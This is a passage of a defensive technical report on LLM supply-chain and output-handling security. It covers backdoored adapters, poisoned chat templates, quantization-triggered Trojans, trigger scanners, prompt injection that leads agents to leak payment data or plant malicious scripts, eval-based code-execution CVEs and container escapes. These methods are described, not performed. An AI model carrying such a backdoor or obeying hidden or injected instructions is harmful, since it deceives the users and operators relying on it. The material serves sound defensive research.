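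The result with 250 web pages may not extend to other behaviours or to commercial assistants. Gibberish is easy to learn, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. A subtler payload, such as adding security holes to code for one company, might need more examples. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* found that safety training failed to remove its backdoors, but they had not been inserted during the first stage of training. Nobody has yet shown the whole attack working, from planted web pages to a finished assistant.

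### A Trojan in an adapter

Developers who want to specialise a model often train an adapter rather than the full set of weights. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction to it:

ΔW = (α / r) AᵀB

Here A and B are small matrices, r is their rank (the number of rows in each), and α sets the strength of the correction. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction to it needs only 65,536. Adapters therefore take little compute to train and are easy to share, and people download them like plug-ins.

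*The Philosopher's Stone* (Dong, Xue and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) showed that an attacker with one consumer graphics card could make a Trojan adapter. One of its two methods, Polished, uses a stronger LLM to rewrite poisoned examples so that the trigger and the attacker's text fit naturally into the conversation. The other, Fusion, turns someone else's popular adapter into a Trojan. The attacker trains a new adapter, and whenever the trigger appears, the training rewards it only for producing the attacker's text, which makes the link between trigger and text extremely strong. The attacker then adds the new adapter's numbers to those of the popular one. The link survives the addition, and the popular adapter keeps the model's ordinary answers sensible.

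One case study connected a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights to a computer's terminal through LangChain. The trigger was a request to download and install a common code editor. The Trojan adapter made the model respond with a command that would instead fetch a script from the attacker's address and run it. The researchers used a harmless "hello world" script in place of malware. They also tested 100 paraphrases of the request, since a real victim wouldn't use the exact words. With the best Fusion adapter, 99% of the replies contained the malicious download and 86% would have executed successfully. None of 100 unrelated commands activated the Trojan.

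The 86% came from the best of three Fusion settings, and the other two reached 28% and 23%. Ordinary poisoning, without either new method, reached 64%. In a second case study, where the attack was meant to make the agent send phishing emails, Fusion failed and ordinary poisoning reached 63%. The attack works, but the attacker has to find the right settings for each task.

A Trojan adapter also has to be good enough for people to want it. Dong and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to compare how Trojan and clean adapters answered ordinary questions. The volunteers rated the Trojan adapters slightly higher and could hardly tell which was which.

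The researchers tried three defences:

- **Inspecting the weights.** They calculated how strongly each adapter amplifies its inputs. The Trojan adapters formed a tight cluster, apart from most adapters on Hugging Face. But a clean adapter trained with the same settings fell into the same cluster, so the test was probably recognising the settings rather than the Trojan.
- **Trying many prompts.** They ran 600 prompts of the general kind that might contain the trigger. At most 22 of them made an adapter produce the attacker's text, although those 22 did resemble the real trigger. The researchers consider this the most promising approach, if a program can learn from each near miss and search for better prompts.
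- **Retraining on clean data.** The Trojans remained effective even after twice as much additional training as the adapters had originally received.

An inspector who already knows the trigger can learn much more. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features identified prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly, but switching off such features does not necessarily stop the behaviour. Removing other features, later in the model's calculation, did suppress the foreign text. This method helps explain how a known backdoor works, but a developer who has just downloaded a model doesn't know what trigger to look for.

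### Hidden instructions in the chat template

A chat template determines the exact text that the model reads, so an attacker can change the model's behaviour without touching its weights. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, took ordinary GGUF files and added fewer than ten lines to the template in each. On every request, the new lines check whether the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase. If m is the conversation, T(m) the text that the original template would produce, and h a hidden instruction, the changed template produces

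T′(m) = h followed by T(m) if the latest user message contains the trigger, and T(m) otherwise.

The hidden instruction goes into the system message, ahead of the application developer's own text. Models learn in training to treat that part of the prompt as authoritative. Neither the user nor the application normally sees the finished prompt, so they would notice only a different answer. Without the trigger, the prompt is identical to the original.

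A sandbox would have stopped the template attack on llama-cpp-python, but it doesn't prevent this one, because the template only inserts a sentence, which is a normal use of a template.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families. They used 500 factual questions for each combination of template (clean or changed) and trigger (present or absent). The trigger was the phrase "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the changed template and the trigger were both present. Either one alone made almost no difference. The models gave fluent wrong answers, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

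Within the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families, the larger models were more vulnerable. Accuracy under attack was 19% for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 0.2% for one with 70 billion. The most resistant model, Qwen3-4B, still answered 68% correctly. The researchers suggest that models that follow instructions better also follow hidden ones better, but they haven't established that this is the cause.

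In repeat tests on four serving engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), success rates differed by less than 5% on average. These tests covered only three models, but the result is unsurprising because each engine runs the template before running the model.

The paper's 3,868 agent episodes cover three fairly small models on two benchmarks. They include runs with a clean template or no trigger, so most were not attacks. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 69% of triggered episodes for GPT-OSS-20B, 61% for Mistral-8B and 19% for Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was never above 0.8%. On Agent Security Bench, Mistral-8B carried out the attacker's action 83% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B did so 34% of the time, but it also chose the malicious tool in 17% of runs with a clean template.

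The benchmarks' own defences against prompt injection mostly had no effect, because they scan for hostile text in emails, web pages and tool descriptions. One defence cut Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36%, but also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

The researchers also uploaded several changed models to Hugging Face and published a screenshot showing that one, a version of Phi-4, had completed the site's scans without a warning. Those scans check for malware, unsafe pickle files and similar dangers, and a template contains none of these. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, said that users are responsible for checking the models they download.

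Two of the paper's four authors work for Pillar Security, a vendor that benefits if customers worry about this kind of attack. However, a separate team at a Chinese university reached similar conclusions. In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in templates for six open and three closed models, and made the models misclassify text with success rates of up to 100%. Hugging Face's checks missed these templates too. When the team asked an LLM to identify malicious templates, it caught only a small fraction of them.

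### Comparing a template with the original

People can read the changed template, a weakness that poisoned weights lack. A developer can extract the template from a downloaded file and compare it line by line with the one the model's original publisher released. Any added condition shows up as a difference, even if the attacker has disguised its purpose. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this.

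They doubt the comparison would work on a large scale, because many people change templates for good reasons, such as adding safety rules or fixing a role marker. A program that rejected every model with a changed template would reject many harmless ones. This is a serious objection for a site like Hugging Face, but less so for a developer choosing one or two models, who needs to read only the lines that differ. The developer can also avoid the comparison by telling the serving engine to use the publisher's template instead of the one in the file, which protects against a malicious redistributor but not a malicious publisher.

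Large sites may be able to check chat templates with less work than their number of files suggests. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct chat templates. A site could check each distinct template once and recognise later copies automatically. The researchers propose flagging templates that test the user's words and then insert instructions into the system message. They acknowledge that an attacker could disguise this pattern, for example by encoding the trigger phrase.

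### Behaviour that appears after conversion

Quantization rounds each weight so that it takes fewer bits to store and the model fits into less memory. For example, if a scheme rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so two models that differ before quantization can be identical afterwards.

In 2024, Kazuki Egashira and colleagues used the rounding in quantization to hide malicious behaviour in LLMs. The attacker first trains a model to misbehave, then calculates how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. The attacker then trains the model to behave well again while keeping every weight within that range. The published model passes its tests, but quantizing it brings back the malicious behaviour.

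That attack worked only on simple schemes with fixed rounding rules. The most popular GGUF schemes, known as k-quants, instead divide the weights into small blocks of 16 or 32 and choose a scale and an offset for each block to keep the rounding errors small. A stored integer Q represents the weight Q × scale + offset. Changing one weight can alter the scale for the whole block, so the attacker can't calculate exact safe ranges.

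Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the attack works with approximate ranges. They fixed the weights that largely determine the scales and let each of the others move only towards its rounded value, which left about 75% to 82% of the weights free to change. Most rounded values stay the same, though the method doesn't guarantee that all do. The attack worked on three models and nine types of k-quant, and one published model could target all nine at once. The difference between the original and quantized versions was 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting the attacker's chosen content, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

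Volunteers often quantize a new model and upload the smaller files for others, and Hugging Face had more than 70,000 k-quant models when the paper appeared. A volunteer who converted a malicious original would distribute a Trojan without knowing it, and anyone who tested the original would find nothing wrong.

However, this kind of Trojan can be easier to catch once conversion has activated it. Quantization itself is the trigger, so the converted model can misbehave without a secret phrase. Ordinary tests therefore have a reasonable chance of exposing the Trojan, as long as they cover the relevant behaviour and the tester runs them on the exact file that will be used. Scores published for the original model don't show how the converted one behaves.

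Compilation creates a similar gap. A deep-learning compiler translates a model into instructions that run efficiently on a particular chip. Egashira and colleagues mention earlier attacks that tampered with the compiler or the compiled weights, which resemble the rigged compiler that Karger and Schell proposed in 1974. A compiler that nobody has tampered with can also change a model's results slightly. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different last digit. In principle, an attacker could train a model so that this small difference changes its answer. The sensible precaution is again to test the compiled model on the kind of chip that will run it.

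### What trigger scanners can find

A developer with a suspicious model would like to recover the trigger without knowing anything about it. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, tries to do this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. Models tend to repeat training data when prompted this way, and backdoored models repeat their poisoned examples especially often. The scanner does this with 510 different settings to get varied output.
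2. It looks for fragments of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It adds each fragment to some ordinary prompts and measures three things: whether the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, whether its choice of next token becomes more certain, and whether its usual answer becomes less likely. All three tend to happen with a real trigger.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

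The team tested it on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed reply to the trigger and five of the six that wrote insecure code. For one of those five, the trigger it found worked but looked nothing like the real one. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

However, 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Backdoored models are presumably rare, so even a 1% false-positive rate could mean that most alarms are false, as with pickle scanners.

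The scanner also needs the model's weights, so a customer who rents a model through a provider can't use it. It is designed to find a fixed trigger that the model memorised during fine-tuning. For the fourth step, the user needs some idea of what bad behaviour looks like, since the team used one test for fixed replies and another for insecure code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

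A trigger that depends on meaning may be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 samples of the model's unprompted output, only one was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have activated it. This suggests that the output may not contain enough information for the later steps to work on, although the test did not use Microsoft's full scanner, which tries many more settings.

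An approximate trigger often works, which helps scanners. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative words could activate a backdoor, wherever they appeared in the prompt. But the poisoned models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger. An attacker who expects a scanner could deliberately train a model to ignore such phrases.

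Another approach is to detect when the model starts to misbehave, without first looking for the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity have done this very accurately in laboratory models. It cautions that the method may fail on a different family of models, or against an attacker who has trained the model to evade a known classifier.

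None of this helps with a poisoned chat template, because the hidden instruction is in neither the training data nor the weights. A scan of a full-precision model could also miss a Trojan that activates only after quantization. A developer therefore needs to compare the template with a trusted copy and test the converted file, even if the weights pass a scan.

### Text does nothing until someone acts on it

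The damage a Behavioural Trojan does depends on who or what acts on its text, as Fogel and colleagues demonstrated with two real agent programs. In the first, a browsing agent bought two items from a mock shop. The changed template contained instructions for the model to send the customer's name, address and card details to the attacker through the browser when the payment form appeared, and then complete the purchase as normal. The model did so in all four trials, but the same text in a chat window would not have sent any data.

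In the second, a coding agent called OpenHands built a web application. When the developer asked it to "make it production ready", the agent improved the project but also inserted a link to the attacker's script. The script could steal a visitor's login details only after the developer published the application and the visitor's browser loaded the script. A review of the agent's changes before publication could have stopped the attack.

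Sometimes a person acts on the model's output. Dong and colleagues trained a medical adapter with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000, and it recommended the attacker's drug more than 92.5% of the time when a question contained the trigger. No protection on the host would prevent a patient from taking that advice.

If a program acts on the model's text, the text must also be in a form the program accepts. The Trojan adapter that downloaded a script wrote the attacker's address in 99% of its replies, but only 86% of the replies contained a command that would have run. None would have run if the application had not connected the model to a terminal.

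## How can a model's output take control of the host?

A model's output can take control of a host only if a program treats part of it as code, a query, a path or a command. Security researchers use the term "sink" for a place where a program interprets text in one of these ways.

Sinks are older than LLMs, and web developers learned long ago to distrust what visitors type into a form. Recent research treats LLMs as a possible new source of untrusted input to the same sinks, according to *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), a paper about programs that offer tools to models through the MCP standard. Developers may be slower to distrust a reply from a model they chose.

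### Where text becomes an action

| Sink | What the program does with the text | The usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Python's eval and exec, or a system shell | Runs it as code or as a command | Using a full interpreter for a small job, such as converting a value |
| Database query (SQL) | Reads it as part of the query | Pasting a value into the query, where it can change the query's meaning |
| File path | Reads, writes or deletes the file at that location | Not checking that the final path stays inside the intended folder |
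| Browser page | Displays it as HTML or Markdown, which can contain scripts, links and images | Inserting it without first making its special characters harmless |
| Object loader (deserialization) | Rebuilds program objects from saved data | Confusing ordinary data with the markers that identify objects |
| Terminal | Prints it, and obeys any control codes in it | Printing raw output without removing those codes |

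The standard remedy for the SQL mistake is to send values to the database separately from the query. This works if the model supplies only a value, such as a customer's name, but not if it writes the whole query. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025), from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, describes a chat feature whose user asks for a query that deletes every table. That query is valid, so the application needs either a check on what the query does or a database account that can't delete tables.

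Browser sinks usually endanger the user more than the host. An NVIDIA team that tests AI systems before release still finds applications that display any image a model's reply refers to. An attacker can get the model to include an image whose web address points to the attacker's server and contains text from the conversation. When the browser requests the image, it sends that text to the attacker without the user clicking anything.

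A model's output can control the terminal that prints it, a risk that is easy to overlook because printing seems harmless. Terminals treat certain invisible character sequences as instructions, which can move the cursor, erase lines or, on some terminals, change the clipboard. If a coding assistant prints raw output, these sequences could hide part of a command from the person who has to approve it.

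### A conversion step in vLLM

The mistake can be small, as in the parser of the serving engine vLLM. The coding model Qwen3-Coder writes its tool requests in XML, so each argument reaches the parser as text. If the tool's description says an argument is an integer, the parser converts the character "3" into the number 3.

In the affected versions, an argument of a type the parser didn't recognise went to Python's eval() function, which runs whatever expression it receives. For a harmless piece of text, such as a list of numbers in brackets, eval() returns a Python list. If the text is a call to an operating-system function, eval() runs that function on the server with all the privileges of the serving engine. The flaw's identifier is CVE-2025-9141, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) gives three conditions for reaching it:

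1. The operator has enabled automatic tool calling.
2. The operator has chosen the Qwen3-Coder parser.
3. The type of an argument is missing from the tool's description, or the parser doesn't recognise it.

The first two are ordinary settings for anyone who runs this model as an agent. The third depends on whoever writes the tool descriptions, which normally arrive with each request. A caller with direct access to the server can therefore arrange it, but someone typing into a shop's chat window can rely on it only if the shop described a tool carelessly.

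GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) lists versions from 0.10.0 up to, but not including, 0.10.1.1 as affected. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, a machine-written summary, reports that version 0.10.1.1 fixed the flaw by removing the call to eval() and that there are no known attacks using the flaw.

A programmer with the username ranpox (2025) contributed the parser on 22 July 2025. An automated reviewer flagged the use of eval() on model output as a critical vulnerability. According to its review, eval() was unnecessary because the code could leave an argument as text if other conversions failed. A maintainer merged the contribution the same day "to unblock model usage". About four weeks later, vLLM (2025) published an advisory and the corrected version.

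The flaw was in the serving engine, where an application developer would not normally look. The shop's developers could have read all their own code without finding a call to eval(). Checking every argument before running a tool would have been too late, because the parser evaluated each argument before passing it on. On a commercial provider's server, the attacker's code might also have reached other customers' prompts.

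### Searching frameworks for sinks

Many applications get their sinks from a framework such as LangChain. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes the first systematic search for these sinks. RCE, or remote code execution, means that an outsider runs a program of their choice on someone else's machine. The researchers looked for public functions that take a user's text, involve a model, and eventually execute code from the user or the model.

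Their tool, LLMSmith, works backwards from a function that runs code, such as exec or eval. It searches the framework for files that mention that function, finds the functions in those files that call it, then looks for their callers, and repeats this until it reaches a function meant for application developers. LLMSmith doesn't track whether an attacker's text would survive every step, so the researchers checked each path by hand.

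The researchers found 51 paths in 11 frameworks, 44 of which could run arbitrary code. Most paths were short, averaging two to six function calls, depending on the framework. The researchers identified 20 vulnerabilities from these paths, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 with a prompt. Auto-GPT, an early agent program, had two paths but no vulnerability in this count, because it ran the model's code inside a container that separated it from the host.

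The team then tested 51 web applications that seemed likely to use the vulnerable functions. Models often made up results for code they hadn't run, so the researchers first asked for outputs such as the hash of a random string, which models of the time couldn't calculate without running code. They successfully attacked 17 applications, 16 through code execution and one through SQL. They could get a reverse shell on the server in 14 cases, and full administrator rights in four of those.

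The researchers deliberately chose likely victims, so this doesn't mean that a third of all LLM applications were vulnerable. Their sample also included many poor targets. Of the 34 applications on which the attacks failed, 13 malfunctioned and another 10 couldn't execute code. The attacks worked on 14 of the 24 applications with public source code but only three of the 27 without it. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to attackers being able to read the public code. That is probably part of the reason, but nine of the closed applications couldn't execute code, compared with one of the open ones, so the two groups weren't equally good targets.

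After the researchers reported their findings, LangChain and LlamaIndex began warning developers about functions that execute code. Later research has looked at a wider range of sinks. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, analysed the source code of 67 agent projects and found that 65 of them contained a total of 23,866 operations that might be security-sensitive, such as running commands, changing files or contacting a network address.

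Such a large number is a poor measure of how many operations an attacker could exploit. Cui gives the example of three tools that contain the same operation for running a command, so a search for that operation alone would flag all three. The first tool runs text that the agent supplies. The second replaces that text with a fixed command before running anything, and the third checks the text against a list of permitted commands.

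Cui's tool found evidence that text from a relevant input might reach 41% of the operations, and found a possible guard, such as a list of permitted commands, for 13%. The other 87% are not necessarily exposed, because many may never receive outside text and the tool may have missed some guards. Cui reproduced 22 cases and found that 20 were guarded well enough not to count as vulnerabilities. Of the other two, one was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure. These cases are too few to estimate how many other operations are exploitable, but they show that a sink needs further investigation before it can be called a vulnerability.

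### Saved replies that turn into objects

Some sinks act on a reply long after the model has written it. LangChain often saves messages and loads them later, and it marks its own objects with a key named "lc" to distinguish them from ordinary data. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), two of LangChain's saving functions did not escape ordinary data that contained this key, meaning they did not label it as plain data. LangChain then treated the data as one of its own objects when loading it.

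Cyata (2025), the security company that discovered the flaw, explains that a model's reply can influence extra fields attached to the message, such as response_metadata. An attacker could use prompt injection to put the marker in one of those fields and wait for LangChain to save and reload it. The advisory listed 12 affected usage patterns, including event streaming, logging, message history and some caches. In several of these, the developer never calls the loading function directly.

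The attacker had less freedom than with a pickle file, because LangChain would rebuild only objects from an approved list. But by default, the loader also replaced references to secrets with the values of environment variables. Cyata found an approved type of object that contacted a network address as soon as LangChain created it. An attacker could combine the two to send a secret key to their own server without seeing the model's reply.

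Cyata found no way to run code just by loading the data, although code could run if the application later filled in a malicious template. The flaw's severity rating of 9.3 out of 10 therefore mainly reflects the theft of secrets, though stolen keys can still give an attacker control of other machines or accounts.

LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, and also changed the default for secrets. The error was a missing step in the code that saves data. Cyata's researcher writes that it had gone unnoticed for two and a half years, and suggests this was because people usually look for this kind of flaw in the code that loads data.

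### A hotel search that ran code

Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents, had a flaw similar to vLLM's, even though its developers had anticipated the danger. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated it with an agent that searches for hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with "Paris" as the city. By default, the tool inserted the city into a short piece of Python and passed the result to eval(). A malicious prompt could make the model supply a "city" that ended the quoted name early and continued with code.

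The developers had put a check in front of eval(). It accepted only one kind of Python expression, rejected a list of dangerous names, and removed Python's built-in functions before running anything. Microsoft's researchers got past it by using names that weren't on the list to reach operating-system functions. With a single prompt, they opened the calculator on the machine running the agent.

This flaw, CVE-2026-26030, affected the Python version of Semantic Kernel before 1.39.4, in agents that used the default search filter with an in-memory store. The fix mostly reverses the old check's logic by permitting only listed kinds of expression and listed functions. A survey like Cui's would have counted the old check as a guard, which is why Cui cautions that finding a guard doesn't prove that it works.

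A second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, let the model copy files to the host without using eval(). Semantic Kernel offered a tool that ran the model's code in an isolated cloud environment, and a helper function that copied files from there to the host. In the version for Microsoft's .NET platform, a developer had accidentally marked this helper as a tool the model could call, and it accepted any destination. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write a program in the isolated environment and copy it to a folder whose contents Windows runs when the user next signs in.

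The model had a helper tool that could write files outside the isolated environment, so the isolation itself had not failed. Version 1.71.0 stopped the model from calling the helper and restricted where the helper could write.

### Three sources of the same harmful text

The same harmful argument could reach vLLM's eval() because a malicious user asked for it, because the model read a prompt injection, or because the model was a Behavioural Trojan. The parser would run it in all three cases.

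| | Malicious user | Prompt injection | Behavioural Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Their own messages | A document, web page or tool result that the model reads | The weights, an adapter or the chat template, before installation |
| Does the attacker need an account? | Usually | No | No |
| Is the attacker's text in the input at the time? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
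| What an input filter can inspect | The malicious request | The planted text | Possibly only an innocent request |
| Can the attacker adapt after a failure? | Yes, by trying again | Yes, by planting different text | Only by getting the victim to install a new version |

How serious a flaw seems depends on the source of the malicious output. vLLM's advisory describes the attacker as an authenticated user, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw below critical because the attacker needs valid login credentials. That reasoning fits a malicious user, but in a prompt injection the authenticated user could be an innocent employee whose assistant reads a hostile web page. If the model contains a Trojan, an ordinary request from that employee could be enough. Restricting a server to employees therefore protects much less against prompt injections and Trojans than the rating implies.

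Only the Trojan needs no input from the attacker at the time of the attack. Its trigger can be something that innocent users often write, like the request to install a common code editor in the adapter experiment by Dong and colleagues. This request contains nothing that an input filter would flag. A poisoned chat template is even harder to catch, because it adds its hidden instruction inside the serving engine, after any filter in the application has checked the messages.

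A Trojan also has disadvantages for the attacker. The attacker has to predict which tools and parsers the victim will use, whereas a malicious user can read an error message and try again within seconds. Some Trojans respond only to a rare phrase, so the attacker may still have to get that phrase into the input, where a filter might catch it.

A model can produce harmful output without an attacker manipulating it. OWASP mentions models that invent software package names, which developers may then try to download. If an attacker has published malware under one of those names, developers who download that package install the malware. A check on the output, such as comparing package names against an approved list, works regardless of why the model wrote the name.

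### Treating output as untrusted

OWASP calls the underlying mistake "improper output handling", which means passing a model's output to other components without sufficient checks. Its main advice is to treat the model like any other user and validate the model's output before it reaches the application's internal functions. Any conversion of special characters has to suit the destination, because text that is harmless in a web page may be dangerous in a database query.

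Comparing a model to a user is helpful but incomplete, because a user has an identity and a set of permissions, while a model's reply can reflect the wishes of anyone whose text it has read or who tampered with it. If a shop's AI assistant reads a supplier's invoice while working for an employee, its next request might follow the supplier's instructions instead of the employee's. The application should give that request no more authority than it would give the least trusted person who could have influenced it.

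NVIDIA advises developers to avoid exec and eval. Instead, the application should work out what action the model's reply calls for and match it to a fixed set of permitted functions. If the application has to run code the model wrote, it should do so in an isolated environment. To prevent leaks through the browser, NVIDIA recommends loading images only from approved sites and showing users the full address of a link before they open it.

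Microsoft's researchers reach a similar conclusion from the Semantic Kernel flaws, writing that "your LLM is not a security boundary". They advise developers to treat any tool argument the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. They also argue that the model wasn't at fault, since it was turning language into tool calls as designed. That is reasonable for prompt injection, but a model with a Behavioural Trojan is itself part of the attack. Fixing the framework would still prevent both prompt injection and a Trojan from running code through the hotel search.

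One objection is that people use agents because software acts on their output. In a June post about another agent framework, Microsoft (2026) writes that reading files, browsing pages and running tools is "exactly what makes them useful". Liu and colleagues also found that security measures could make an application slower and limit its features. Two of the applications they tested ran the model's code in the user's browser, which removed the danger to the server. But the browser supported only some of the libraries the code might need, and the first visit could be very slow because the browser had to download a Python interpreter.

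The objection is weak for most of the flaws described here, because fixing them removed almost nothing that people wanted from the software. vLLM didn't need eval() to handle an unfamiliar argument, and a hotel search can compare city names without running Python. LangChain's users gained nothing when it mistook ordinary data for an object.

The objection is much stronger for a coding agent or a data-analysis assistant, whose purpose is to run programs that the model writes. Several of the LangChain functions that LLMSmith flagged had this purpose. The application can check that the program is valid Python, but no check can reliably determine whether an arbitrary new program is harmful. Permitting only a fixed set of functions has a similar limit, since the shop's assistant could still cancel the wrong order by calling a permitted function with a valid order number. In these cases, the developer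 has to limit the damage by restricting what the program or function can access.

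## How well can the host be protected from the model's output?

A developer can protect the host itself fairly well. Malicious code in a virtual machine with no network connection or secret keys can steal little and cannot easily escape. The files, accounts and data the model needs for its work are much harder to protect, because the application has to give the model some access to them.

### Checking the text before acting on it

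The simplest defence is to replace a powerful interpreter with a weak one. JSON, a common format for structured data, can express numbers, text, lists and named fields, but it cannot call a function. In CVE-2025-9141, vLLM's parser passed unfamiliar arguments to eval(), which let an attacker run code. Reading those arguments as JSON would have prevented this.

A typed schema adds rules for each argument. It might require an order number to be a positive whole number and a currency to be one of three codes. For databases, the equivalent is the parameterised query, which keeps values separate from the command. A fixed list of permitted actions stops the model from calling any function the developer didn't choose.

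Filtering dangerous text before it reaches a powerful interpreter works less well. NVIDIA warns that even when exec or eval is deep inside a library and behind filters, an attacker can get a command through by wrapping it in enough layers of obfuscation.

Strict parsing and schemas don't depend on the model's cooperation, so they work just as well if the model is a Trojan. But they check only the form of a request. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send the July invoices to a supplier, and the model calls the email tool with these arguments:

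- recipient: accounts@northgate.example
- attachment: july-invoices.pdf

The call passes every check because the address is well formed, the file exists, and the employee is allowed to send it. But the address belongs to an attacker, who planted it in a document that the model read while looking up the supplier, and nothing in the call shows why the model chose it. The developer could stop this attack by requiring the recipient to be on a list of known suppliers, but the model could still send the invoices to the wrong supplier on the list.

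### What a sandbox shares with the host

An application that runs programs written by a model needs a sandbox as well as these checks. OpenAI reported that AI agents ran commands on its own research computers in July 2026.

Every sandbox shares something with the host, and code can escape only through a flaw in the shared part or through access that the developer has granted. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs use the kernel through system calls.

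| Sandbox | How it separates the code | What it still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Gives the code its own memory | The kernel, and every file and connection its account can use |
| Container | Gives the code its own view of files, processes and the network | The kernel, and the privileged software that sets up containers |
| Container with a system-call filter | Also blocks system calls the code shouldn't need | The kernel, through the remaining calls |
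| gVisor (Google) | Answers most system calls in a separate program, which acts as a substitute kernel | The smaller set of kernel functions that gVisor itself uses |
| Firecracker (Amazon) | Runs a small virtual machine with its own kernel | The processor, the host's virtualisation software and a few simulated devices |
| WebAssembly | Confines the code to a block of memory and a limited set of instructions | The process that runs it, and any functions that process provides |

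A flaw in almost any part of the Linux kernel that a container can reach may let code take over the host. gVisor and Firecracker add a layer that an attacker usually has to break first, but gVisor slows programs that make many system calls, and each Firecracker virtual machine needs memory for its own kernel. WebAssembly starts with no access to files or the network, but it can run only software converted to its format. Liu and colleagues saw this limitation in the applications that ran Python in the user's browser.

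None of these sandboxes can block harmful uses of a permitted function while allowing legitimate ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. A small virtual machine or gVisor would contain malware, but a prompt injection could still make the agent send private data in a plausible message.

### How GPU access weakens a container

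A container can't use an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) until software on the host connects the container to the GPU's driver. Many cloud services use NVIDIA's Container Toolkit for this. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host, outside the container and with high privileges.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in this helper, CVE-2025-23266. The helper accepted settings from the container's image, the package of files that a container starts from. An attacker could include a setting that made the helper load a library from the same image, which would run the attacker's code on the host with full administrator rights. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as 9.0 out of 10. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit in July 2025. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation in an assessment from that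 month, which is included in MITRE's official record.

The attack needs a malicious image, so code that a model writes inside a running container couldn't carry out the attack unless it could also start new containers. Cloud companies that run customers' images on shared machines face the greatest danger, but a developer who downloads a ready-made AI image is also exposed.

Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit the year before. It concludes that containers are not a strong barrier and recommends adding at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. Wiz sells cloud security, so it has an interest in giving this advice, but two complete escapes through one component support it. Developers can often avoid the problem by running the code the model writes in a separate sandbox without a GPU, since the model needs a GPU but its code usually doesn't.

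### Limiting the network and keeping keys outside

Code with unrestricted network access can send out anything it can read, so the safest setting is no network access. If the code needs some access, a proxy outside the sandbox can forward requests to approved addresses and block the rest.

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that a list of approved sites is a coarse control. Fetching a public web page is normally harmless, but the request can leak a secret if the code puts that secret in the page's address. Approving a large site such as GitHub, even for good reasons, also creates a risk because an attacker can have an account there.

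Secret keys should also stay outside the sandbox. A small program called a broker can receive each request from the sandbox, check it, attach the key and forward it. Malicious code could still send the broker a harmful request, but it couldn't copy the key and use it later from another machine.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends running a model that may contain a Trojan in a process without network credentials, with software outside that process limiting the operations, destinations, arguments, volume and rate of its requests. In this setup, the model can't make up web addresses or email recipients, and it can't reach the storage that holds the logs. For the most sensitive work, the paper recommends running the model on an isolated network and having someone review everything that leaves it. According to the paper, this is much safer than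 giving a "trusted" model free access, whatever its source.

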